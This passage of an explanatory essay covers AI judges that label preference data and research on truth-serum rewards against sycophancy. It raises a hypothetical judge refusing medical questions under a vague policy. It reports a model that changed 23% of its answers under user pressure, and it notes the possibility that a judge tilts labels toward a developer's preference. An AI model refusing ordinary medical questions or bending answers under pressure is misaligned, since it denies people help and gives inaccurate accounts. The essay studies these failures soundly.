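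Uniformity helps if the developer wants its policy applied and has written it clearly. If the policy is vague, one mistaken reading can affect every label. A single AI judge that takes "avoid harm" to mean "refuse medical questions" may choose the refusal every time, whereas among 100 people, some will probably choose the ibuprofen explanation, and their disagreement will show that the question is contested.

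AI labels are also doubtful evidence of what people want. A survey for the Community Alignment dataset compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the answers of 21 models. The values in the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The survey measured what models write, not what they would choose as judges, but a judge built from such a model could favor the same narrow range of values. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne also discusses, an outside group chosen for a quality such as representativeness writes the principles. The AI then applies that group's wishes instead of the developer's, though it can still misread them.

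AI judges may also respond to hints. The main model that Mytsyk and colleagues tested changed 23% of its answers to true-or-false questions when a user pressured it. They then trained it with the Bayesian truth serum as the reward. The model answered each question many times, predicted its other answers, and earned more for answers that were more common than predicted. After this training, it changed 4% of its answers under pressure, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the training data did not include the correct answers. The method needed considerably more computing power than the alternatives that used correct answers.

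The Peer Truth Serum also reduced sycophancy in tests by Mytsyk and colleagues, who conjecture that both schemes work because they give rarer answers higher rewards. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related idea to evaluate models, scoring an answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. Neither paper tested whether an AI judge adjusts preference labels to suit a developer.

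Developers could test that fairly cheaply by giving the same judge the same pairs twice, once with a note that the company prefers caution and once without it, and counting how many choices change. A human judge might remember the first round, but a model can compare each pair with no memory of earlier ones.
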